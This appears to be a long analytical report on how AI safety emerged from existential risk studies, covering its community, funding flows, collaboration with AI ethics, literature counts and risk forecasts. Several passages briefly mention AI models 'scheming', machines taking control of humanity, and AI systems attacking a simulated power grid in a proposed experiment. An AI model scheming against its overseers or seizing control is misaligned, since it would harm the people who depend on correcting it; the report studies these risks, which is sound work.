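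People can now make a career in AI safety without going through existential risk studies. The MATS programme, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier, and was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Its graduates can look for work at AI companies or at specialised non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which tests the most advanced models.

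AI safety also developed its own ideas about which work counts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a tendency to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, and another to treat it as a branch of safety engineering. They object to both because either can marginalize research on discrimination, privacy and misinformation, even though AI also causes harm in these areas.

### How the community maintains itself

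Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, in their 2024 study in the journal *First Monday*, treat the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined what its members did in four settings:

1. **Web forums and career advice.** A student worried about AI might join a university group, read *Superintelligence*, follow the online debates and decide to work on AI safety. The forums supply ideas, and the advisers help turn them into jobs.
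2. **Forecasting.** Members estimate when AI will reach certain abilities and how likely disaster is, which affects how urgent the work seems and what people work on first.
3. **Research papers.** Members turn shared concerns into technical problems. Many papers circulate on the same forums, so readers often already know the ideas behind them.
4. **Prize competitions.** Sponsors offer money for work on questions the community considers important, and can draw in people who had not studied them before.

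Ahmed and colleagues found that these activities reinforce one another. Someone may discover the subject on a forum, choose a career because of a forecast, and later write papers for the same forum. Members then carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. In 2022, money from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund greatly sped up this growth, and the community survived the fund's collapse.

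They conclude that effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk are foundational to AI safety, which complicates the claim that it became a separate field. AI safety researchers no longer worked from the list of hazards, but they kept much of the thinking that had produced it.

The study shows how ideas and people move through the community, but not whether the resulting research is good. It also deliberately covers little about other groups, so it can't show that AI safety depends more on personal trust than other young fields do. Princeton CITP, where Ahmed presented the work, announced that the same team was also studying how alignment researchers work, which could help in judging the quality of the research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct to address reliance on personal trust. The code would require researchers to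 share their materials publicly and document their claims, so that outsiders could challenge them.

### How little AI safety and AI ethics connect

Roytburg and Miller measured another boundary, between AI safety and AI ethics (the study of discrimination, accountability and other harms from AI systems already in use). They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 on safety or ethics. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that were safety terms, so a paper with only safety terms scored 1 and one with only ethics terms scored 0. Only 9.5% scored in between.

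They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% joined people from the same camp. That is a large division, since the figure would have been about half if authors in two groups of this size had ignored the boundary when choosing collaborators.

But 51% of the authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects, by the study's own count. The percentages Roytburg and Miller give for each camp fit the total exactly if the links involve only two groups, safety and ethics. They seem to have either left out the authors who worked on both or assigned each one to a side. Either way, the headline figure leaves out a good deal of contact between the two camps.

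The researchers also claim that the connection between the camps is fragile because it depends on a few well-connected people. To test this, they kept the network unchanged but shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

| Measure | Actual network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics connections that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same, for the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
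| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows show that a few prolific authors would hold the network together almost regardless of who worked on what. When the researchers removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share for the top 1% fell to zero in both versions. The third row is better evidence of separation, because authors in opposite camps are harder to connect than they would be by chance.

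Roytburg and Miller attribute the gap mainly to social and institutional barriers, because the two camps often work on similar problems. For example, safety researchers try to see inside AI models, while ethics researchers want companies to explain automated decisions. Roytburg and Miller also describe two complaints that keep the camps apart. Ethics researchers say talk of extinction diverts money and talent from people AI is harming now, and engineers say calls for justice are hard to turn into instructions for building a model. A map of collaborations cannot show which of these causes matters most.

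The result is relevant to the systemic case because AI ethics researchers also look for the causes of failure in institutions and society. Safety researchers who rarely work with them may miss the vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues describe. But the study did not include virologists, volcanologists or disaster researchers, so it does not show how far AI safety has moved from the study of the other risks on the original list. It also left out forum posts and papers that appeared only online, where much AI safety work first circulates.

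### Whether leaving academia cost rigour

AI safety's independence from universities may have made its research less reliable. Transformer reports that specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal parts do, "reinvent" methods because they ignore mainstream academic work. It also cites researchers who in 2025 compared studies of "scheming" by AI models with research on ape language fifty years earlier, when scientists who hoped to find language had read too much into what the animals did. The researchers worried that the AI studies came from a small, overlapping group of people who already expected dangerous AI soon.

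Personal ties add to the concern. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area live with, work with or date one another, and a few donors connected with effective altruism fund much of the work. In a 2023 post, Krueger listed reasons researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual places. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

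Researchers in the community have good answers to some of this. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, head of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time on papers. Universities also lack the computing power to train the largest models, and their researchers often can't see inside companies' models.

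The peer review system they left wasn't working well either. Overworked reviewers in computer science have been using ChatGPT to write their reports often enough that ICML publicly condemned the practice. Machine learning researchers in general now read most of the important papers online before a conference accepts them. Discussion on the AI safety forums can be quicker and more detailed than a formal review.

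These replies justify avoiding slow journals, but not relying on readers who share the researchers' assumptions. Researchers can post a paper online and still send it to a sceptical expert afterwards. Those who move into companies face a different problem, commercial pressure. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier for staff to make claims about how good AI would become than about its drawbacks. Researchers who chose non-profits or forums were partly trying to escape that pressure.

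Most of the evidence on both sides is testimony. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), is also one of the largest funders of AI safety. That makes the article's criticism more notable, but it is no substitute for measurement. Someone could repeat a random sample of experiments from forum posts, company reports and conference papers, and compare how many replicate in each group. If the forum results failed much more often, that would be good evidence that leaving academia had made the research less rigorous.

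### Where the two cases conflict

Despite their opposing slogans, both sides think that grouping dangers by how bad they could be gives too little guidance on how to prevent them. Their concerns are also compatible, because someone can believe both that electricity grids need manual controls and that a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

The two cases differ on whether making society less fragile would do much to reduce the worst danger from AI. If it would, spending on grain stores, secure power stations and better international agreements is also spending on AI safety, and engineers should work closely with disaster researchers and social scientists. If it would not, this spending helps with other catastrophes but leaves the main problem with AI unsolved, and an additional researcher would do more good working on how to control AI.

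Separating AI from other risks has a drawback even if supporters of separation are right about superintelligence, because less capable systems may cause great harm first. But fully merging the study of these risks has a drawback too. Arnscheidt and colleagues report that wider research on how risks emerge from the global system has produced little about nuclear weapons, pandemics or advanced AI, because it has concentrated on climate change. AI safety might have received less attention in that research than it did on a simple list of risks.

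Experiments could test part of the disagreement. Researchers could let AI systems attack a simulated power network, repair its weaknesses one at a time, and measure how often the attacks still succeed. A steady fall in the success rate with each repair would favour the systemic case. If the systems kept finding new routes, and more capable ones found them faster, that would favour treating AI as a separate problem of control. The results would be better evidence about present systems than about a superintelligence, but the trend across several generations of models would be informative.

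Better descriptions of possible disasters would help too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that warnings about extinction are mostly vague, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's AI could become a catastrophic threat. If detailed accounts by independent groups mostly involved the same few weak points, such as power grids or biological laboratories, protecting those would be a good use of money. If the accounts had little in common except an AI that its makers could not control, there would be more reason to concentrate on the AI itself.

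## Did money and attention move the field toward AI?

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than five times as much to work on AI as to biosecurity. Jaan Tallinn favoured AI even more heavily in his grants that year. Donors who feared AI may have drawn researchers away from other dangers, or they may have funded researchers who had already turned to AI and wanted to do that work anyway.

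In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive writes that from 2015 the foundation "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". But Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes were already working on AI by then, so the foundation's money came too late to start the shift towards AI, though it may have determined how large the shift became.

The MATS training programme shows how this could happen. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to students connected with Stanford's existential risk group for a side project, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. It began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It grew into MATS, which now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. The students had chosen AI before the grant arrived, but many of the later fellows might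 have done something else if the programme had stayed small.

### Coefficient Giving's grants

On 1 December 2021 Cremer and Kemp added up the grants in the foundation's public database. The foundation had given about $332 million across three categories: $196 million (59%) for potential risks from AI, $99 million (30%) for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million (11%) for general projects on global catastrophic risks.

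Cremer and Kemp cautioned that not all the AI grants concerned existential risk. They also mention the foundation's $55 million grant to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. If the foundation counted that grant as AI spending, it made up 28% of the AI total. But even if half the AI money had nothing to do with existential risk, the other half would roughly equal everything the foundation had spent on biosecurity.

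Later figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The first row of the table is Cremer and Kemp's count.

| Period | AI | Biosecurity | AI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants to December 2021 | $196m | $99m | 66% |
| 2024 | $168m | $30m | 85% |
| 2025 | $351m | $65m | 84% |
| 2026 | Over $1bn expected for the year | Over $150m so far | Not yet known |

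The rows are not fully comparable. The first covers several years, and the later AI figures include "fieldbuilding", some of which Cremer and Kemp might have counted under global catastrophic risks. But AI's lead over biosecurity grew from about 2:1 to more than 5:1, which is too large a change for differences in categories alone to explain.

Between 2024 and 2025, however, the lead did not grow, because both budgets more than doubled. Biosecurity then received more in part of 2026 than in the previous two years combined. At this foundation, at least, AI funding has not grown by taking money from biosecurity. The foundation is very worried about AI, but it has also become a much larger donor to biosecurity, one of the other risks on the original list.

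Other risks have received less money. The foundation's separate fund for catastrophic risks outside its AI and biosecurity programmes has given more than $400 million. But according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, this fund also focuses mainly on AI and bioengineering, rather than on risks such as volcanoes, nuclear war and threats to food supplies. It pays for research fellowships, career changes and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement.

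### From paying to steering

Coefficient Giving says it gave AI safety researchers a lot of freedom in the early years, because the field was small and nobody knew which approaches would work. Its grantmakers are now more active. The foundation encourages organisations it trusts to spend more, and sees it as part of its job to help create organisations it thinks should exist. In 2026 it approved a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. That is about as much as all its biosecurity grants for the year so far.

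The foundation also gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after the first conversation. If the institute succeeds, the grant will have helped draw in mathematicians who would otherwise have studied something else.

The foundation gives two main reasons for its hurry. Its staff think AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and they expect a wave of new donors, so they want organisations to be ready to use the money. In March 2026 the chief executive warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but in August alone the foundation committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

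In the same letter, the chief executive describes a trap in which funders think they have all the answers and treat the people they fund "almost like subcontractors". But a foundation can change what people study without giving orders if it funds one subject far more generously than the others.

### Tallinn, Buterin and the Future Fund

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, he was the only funder in its 2025 round, which recommended $34.33 million. Twelve advisers estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each adviser and could adjust the final amounts. One adviser, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had helped build the Cambridge centre, so people from the field also influence its funders.

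*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on an effective altruism forum, sorts the 89 recipients by subject. AI received about 86% of the money, biosecurity 7%, and all other global catastrophic risks together less than 1%, or roughly $161,000. The rest went to other subjects, such as fertility and forecasting. Because some organisations work on more than one subject, each share is the average of a lowest and a highest estimate. For AI, these were 82% and 89%.

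The author has the impression that Tallinn's fund used to support a wider range of work, including more on nuclear war and on preparing for any kind of catastrophe, but the post gives no figures for those years. It also reports that many earlier grantees had moved mainly into AI in the previous year or two. They may have moved because of the funding, but AI also progressed rapidly in those years, which could have persuaded donors and researchers separately to focus on it.

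Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute can't have caused its turn to AI, because the institute had made AI its main subject six years earlier. The institute's *Finances* names Buterin as its largest donor "by far" and describes the gift as unconditional. His money did make the institute a large funder. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants, while raising little new money. Elon Musk's 2015 gift is harder to interpret, because it came just as the institute was turning to AI.

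The AI safety community survived the loss of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which collapsed with his cryptocurrency business, FTX, in November 2022. This suggests that people weren't working on AI only because he paid them, but it is a rough test of money's influence because other donors were giving more. The totals in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $18 million for 2022 and $42 million for 2023. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave people a new reason to work on AI.

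The field still depends on a few very rich people, though more than before. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview, an organisation that helps donors choose grants, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. More donors would make researchers less dependent on any one of them, but wouldn't broaden the field if they all wanted to fund AI.

### Career advice and small grants

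Young people also rely on advice when choosing a subject. 80,000 Hours, a charity that grew out of effective altruism, recommends careers in which people can do the most good. For years it covered many problems, including pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on AGI, which it thought companies could plausibly build by 2030.

In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the charity 80,000 Hours said it would keep its old articles online but planned few new ones on subjects unrelated to AGI. It would do "little to no investigation" of careers outside AI, and its job board would set a higher bar for jobs outside AI. It still planned to give advice on biosecurity where it overlaps with AI.

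The charity had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for nine years it still helped people work on other risks. The ranking stayed the same, but the charity changed its view of how soon AGI might arrive and how thinly it could spread its staff. The announcement doesn't mention pressure from donors.

80,000 Hours accepted that its decision would make other subjects more neglected, and hoped that someone would start a new organisation to advise people on careers in biosecurity or nuclear security. Effective altruists count neglect as a reason to work on a problem, so each person who leaves biosecurity for AI should make the next person's work on biosecurity a little more valuable. But this will do little to draw people back to other risks if nobody is advising newcomers about them.

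Smaller grants have narrowed in the same way. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, is closing, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Its average grant was about $43,000, enough to pay one person for several months. The new fund has a different team and supports much of the same kind of work. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, however, it excludes biosecurity and nuclear projects for now unless they also involve AI.

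### What the papers are about

The publication record looks different. Jehn, Engler and colleagues made the first systematic map of the field's literature in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025). In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". They found 3,437 documents, far more than Sundaram and Mani found in Scopus, probably in part because OpenAlex can also search the full text of many papers.

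They grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it. If 100 documents in the collection cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, sharing it adds only 1/100 to the link between any two of them. If just two documents cite an obscure study of crops after a volcanic eruption, sharing it adds 1/2. Software then looks for groups of strongly linked documents.

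About half the documents had too few references in common with the rest to join any cluster. The researchers checked these by hand for important work. They also removed clusters in which "existential risk" meant something else, such as the danger an illness poses to one patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters for the review.

| Cluster | Typical subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, classifications, ways to estimate rare risks |
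| Artificial intelligence | Extinction, nearer harms, the moral status of digital minds |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe |
| Governance | International rules, especially for geoengineering |
| Pandemics | Mostly lessons from COVID-19 |
| Transhumanism | Whether altering human biology would raise or lower the risks |
| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people after an eruption or a nuclear war |
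| Risk management and mitigation | Crises that spread through connected systems |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in how people judge disasters |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology and its possible misuse |

The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Output fell briefly in 2020, when every cluster except pandemics stagnated or declined. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers turned to COVID-19. If so, the pandemic led some of them to change subject within months, without a donor having to persuade them.

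In a typical year about a quarter of the documents are about AI, and climate change is a close second. AI also appears in nearly every other cluster, for instance as a danger to health or as something that makes other technologies more dangerous. Jehn and colleagues write that the field's attention to AI "has intensified over time". That claim is hard to reconcile with their finding that each cluster's share has stayed fairly stable since about 2010. They also write that Bostrom mentioned AI only in passing in 2002, although superintelligence appears in two of his four classes of existential risk.

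Nuclear war has no cluster, though some papers on food supplies take it as their starting point. Research on asteroids and ecosystem collapse is also largely missing. Priorities outside the field are very different. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2020 study of the United Nations digital library, which found that 69% of mentions of existential hazards were about nuclear war.

A difference in vocabulary is a good partial explanation for AI's large share of the papers on existential risk. Scholars of nuclear war had their own field long before anyone spoke of existential risk, and they have no need for the term. Research on advanced AI had no established field, so more of it used the new term.

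A small number of people write much of this literature. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most. Denkenberger belongs to the food security cluster, where a small group writes most of the papers. Authors in the United States and Britain produce about 60% of the literature. Around 75% of all authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. The gender estimates come from software that guesses from first names, which can be wrong about individuals but is less likely to mislead about a difference this large.

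The method also misses a lot. It only finds papers that use one of the two phrases, and detailed studies often use neither. Jehn's own work on using seaweed as food after a nuclear war is missing for this reason. Much of the technical research on AGI is also missing, since it appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum. Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which only a small fraction of AI alignment research had appeared through academic channels. Several of them work in the field they were mapping, and they decided which clusters were relevant. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, but this doesn't seem to have biased them toward AI, since they call for more research on other risks.

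### Why AI has more of the money than of the papers

The two kinds of evidence look very different side by side.

| What was counted | AI's share | Next largest subject |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants to December 2021 | 59% | Biosecurity, 30% |
| Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants, 2025 | 84% | Biosecurity, 16% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 86% | Biosecurity, 7% |
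| Documents in a typical year, Jehn and colleagues | About 25% | Climate change, slightly less |

Some of the difference comes from cost. Safety experiments on large AI models need expensive computing, and the people who can run them could earn far more at AI companies. Coefficient Giving tells its grantees to budget for both. Someone who studies the food supply after an eruption may need little more than a salary and a computer. Much of the AI money was also never meant to produce papers. Tallinn's 2025 grants include $783,000 for a centre that supports journalism about AI and $1.6 million for an AI policy institute.

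Vocabulary probably matters more. Silva and Oduro counted about twice as many AI safety papers at ten conferences as there are documents on all risks in Jehn and colleagues' review. Most of the researchers who wrote those safety papers had no reason to use the phrase "existential risk" in a paper about training a model. If researchers moved from existential risk studies into AI safety, much of their work would then be counted in the AI safety literature instead. AI's share in Jehn and colleagues' map could therefore stay at a quarter while the number of people working on AI grew enormously.

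Climate change, by contrast, comes second in the papers but has no category of its own in any of these funding counts. Governments, universities and other foundations already pay for climate research, so scholars can write about catastrophic warming without asking Tallinn or Coefficient Giving for money. For the same reason, the donors' shares don't measure total spending on these dangers, only what the funders closest to the field chose to add.

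Timing could also explain part of the gap. Jehn and colleagues collected their documents in July 2024, before the largest increases in AI funding. A grant approved in 2025 may take two or three years to produce a journal article.

AI's steady share of papers counts against the strongest version of the steering argument, that researchers in existential risk studies simply wrote about whatever paid best. Open Philanthropy had given AI nearly $200 million by the end of 2021, yet researchers kept writing about climate, food and governance. The food security cluster first appeared in 2015, the year the foundation says it began funding AI safety.

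But these researchers may have less funding as a result. Several of the most prolific belong to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed everyone if sunlight or industry fails. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $30,000 for the alliance, less than 0.1% of its total, after an advance of $40,000. The alliance may well have other donors, but a young researcher comparing that sum with the $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the same round could reasonably conclude that AI offered a safer career.

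The evidence fits a gradual growth in donors' influence better than either simple explanation. Before about 2015, a small number of researchers turned to AI with little money from large donors interested in it. Donors then helped that group grow much faster than the rest of the field. By 2025 and 2026, they were also deciding what many newcomers would work on, through new AI institutes, career advice and funds that exclude other subjects. Nobody has measured how many of those newcomers would have chosen AI anyway.

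### Evidence that could settle the question

Rejected grant applications would help most in testing whether funding moved researchers toward AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers give numerical estimates for each applicant. A researcher with access to those estimates could compare people who narrowly missed a grant for work on biosecurity or nuclear war with people who narrowly received one. The two groups would be much alike apart from the money. If those who missed out later moved into AI more often, that would be strong evidence that funding steered them.

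The end of the Future Fund allows a similar comparison, because FTX collapsed for reasons unrelated to the quality of anyone's research. A researcher could follow people who lost promised grants and see whether those working on pandemics found new support as easily as those working on AI. The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund will soon make a smaller version of the same study possible. A researcher could also compare the careers of people who sought advice from 80,000 Hours just before and just after March 2025, though AI progress over the same months would make the results harder to interpret.

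Dates alone would be less useful, because a scholar whose first paper on AI came out before their first AI grant might have written it in the hope of getting one. Interviews could help separate conviction from ambition, especially if the interviewer asked what people would study with a guaranteed salary and no conditions. The interviews would have to include people who left the field, and be anonymous, since some of Cremer and Kemp's reviewers were afraid of offending funders. The interviewer should also ask to see old grant proposals, because people may not remember accurately why they changed subject.

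## What the shared list did to ideas about AI

Grants and career advice affected how many people worked on AI, and the shared list may have affected how they thought about it. Someone who studies AI alongside plagues and nuclear war will want to know how likely AI is to kill everyone, while an engineer unaware of the other risks might start with a program that doesn't work as intended. But AI researchers, governments and companies could have reached many of the same ideas without the list.

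### One probability for each danger

Existential risk researchers compare dangers by the probability that each will cause a catastrophe by a given date. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey estimated these probabilities, and Toby Ord published the best-known set in *The Precipice* in 2020. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeated his main estimates for existential catastrophe over a hundred years: 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war. He thought the climate risk had since fallen and the nuclear risk had risen, but that no risk had changed enough to need a new estimate.

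Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post by a researcher who admired the book, quotes this warning. Even with that margin, the researcher found the estimates surprisingly confident.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over periods of up to two years. From June to October they made forecasts, argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for those the organisers rewarded people who best predicted what the other participants would say. They also gave prizes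 for good arguments.

The table sets Ord's figures beside the tournament's medians. "Extinction" there means fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: a tenth of humanity killed within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% |
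| Pandemics, natural and engineered | 3.3% | 0.012% | 1% | 1.8% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 6% | 9% |

Ord and the superforecasters disagree on the ratios between the risks, though Rose Hadshar and the institute, in their account of the AI results, write that the two agree. Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, and the superforecasters put it at about 5 times. The superforecasters also thought nuclear war was more likely than a pandemic to cause extinction, the reverse of Ord's order, and more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

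Some of the difference comes from the definitions. Ord's estimate for AI includes a future in which machines take control and people survive without any say. The tournament counted only deaths, which made AI easier to compare with a virus but left out half of Bostrom's original definition. Some forecasters argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. That is a good reason to lower an estimate of extinction, but it doesn't affect who would be in charge afterwards.

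Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. When the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

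Some of the gap may reflect who took part. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biology and nuclear war, so the figures may partly reflect how dangerous someone thinks the world is. The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages.

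The method works better where there is a historical record. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a summary that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, gives the median probability that a natural pathogen will kill a tenth of humanity as 1% among superforecasters and 0.85% among biological experts. For extinction from any pathogen, the experts' figure was more than 80 times the superforecasters', though only seven experts answered.

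### How the forecasts have held up

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the organisers could score by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million.

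Forecasters also underestimated AI in other contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a series that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept expecting too little progress.

These errors weaken one argument for low estimates, that powerful AI is far away. By the superforecasters' own figures, accepting that AGI will arrive by 2070 should more than quadruple the estimated risk. But the results don't support the experts' 3% either, because the institute found no correlation between accuracy on the scored questions and beliefs about long-term risk. More questions will be scored in 2030, including whether Bostrom, one of the field's founders, has affirmed by then that AGI exists.

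Ranking also creates a problem called the "optimizer's curse". Suppose two dangers each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000. Estimates of the familiar one are off by a factor of 2 and estimates of the unfamiliar one by a factor of 100, with errors equally likely in either direction. Half of all estimators will put the unfamiliar danger first, at 1 in 10. The other half will put the familiar one first and overstate it by a factor of 2 at most. So when a poorly understood danger such as AI tops a list, some of its lead may come from error. The same uncertainty could lead people to dismiss a real danger, as half of these estimators would.

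People would probably have put numbers on AI risk without the list. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, connect the popular term "p(doom)" with a survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median of 5% to outcomes such as human extinction. Researchers can run such a survey without asking about other risks, such as volcanoes, although Dafoe, who led Oxford's AI governance team, was one of this survey's authors. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel about AI alone, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Some critics object to putting numbers on AI risk at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that governments must set priorities but argues that these estimates can't help them do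 it.

The list's more distinctive contribution was to give AI a single row. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* distinguishes five things that "unaligned AI" might mean:

- a machine that pursues its own aims
- a machine that tries to obey but makes a terrible mistake
- a machine that faithfully serves a tyrant
- a machine that serves values humanity would reject on reflection
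- a system with no aims at all that upsets the nuclear balance

Ord wrote mainly about the first, and it is unclear how many of the others his 1 in 10 estimate includes. These dangers have different remedies, so a single probability is little help in choosing among them.

### Ranking AI above an equally likely danger

Effective altruists rank problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks AI and climate change each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that the two catastrophes would be equally bad. Suppose also that a 1% increase in spending on either danger would remove one thousandth of its risk.

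| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 1% |
| Current spending | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Increase from an extra $10 million | 0.001% | 1% |
| Resulting fall in the chance of catastrophe | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

If an equal percentage increase in spending does as much good on either problem, the extra money does a thousand times as much good on AI. It would do more good on climate change only if such an increase were more than a thousand times as effective there.

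Superforecasters in the tournament thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Yet when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, they put nuclear risk first and AI second when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on the risks. Hadshar and the institute suggest that forecasters saw AI as underfunded. Superforecasters also thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, which may have played a part, but that can't explain why the order changed between the two questions.

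The calculation assumes that money spent on AI safety reduces the danger at a certain rate, but nobody knows whether it does so at that rate, or at all. The neglectedness figure also depends on which spending is counted. Much of the world's climate spending pays for wind farms and power lines that would make sense even if extreme warming were impossible. Someone who counted only research on the worst cases would find climate change far more neglected. AI's advantage also shrinks as donors act on it. In this example, a tenfold rise in AI spending would cut the advantage from a thousand to a hundred.

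People have not applied the method strictly. Ord gave a 1 in 50 chance to a group of "other" human-caused dangers, such as nanotechnology and permanent dictatorship, and 1 in 30 to dangers nobody has foreseen. Both figures are at least 20 times his estimate for climate change. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that the career charity 80,000 Hours nevertheless recommended work on climate change and nuclear security, but did not recommend work on any of Ord's "other" dangers by name.

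Effective altruists developed these tests while comparing charities for the global poor, so they would have ranked causes even without Bostrom's list. But without it, they might have compared AI mainly with malaria. The list encouraged them to compare AI with climate change and nuclear war, as competing threats to humanity's future.

### Rules borrowed from bombs and biology

Existential risk researchers also looked to the other dangers for ways to control AI. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram (2023) argues that people who worry about such risks too readily assume that only control from above can make science safe. Bertrand Russell wanted a world government with a monopoly of military force, and Sundaram sees a similar idea in Bostrom's proposals for global surveillance and policing.

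Arms control is a milder version, in which governments agree to limit something they can count, such as warheads, and check that the others comply. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the advanced computer chip. Few companies can make the best chips, and training a leading model takes many of them. But copying a finished model costs almost nothing, and a chip in a data centre looks the same whether people are using it to design a medicine or a weapon. Companies also want AI for ordinary business, so a limit would cost them far more than a limit on warheads does. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022. Ord describes the aim as keeping them out of China, and rivalry between the two countries would explain that policy without any theory of existential risk.

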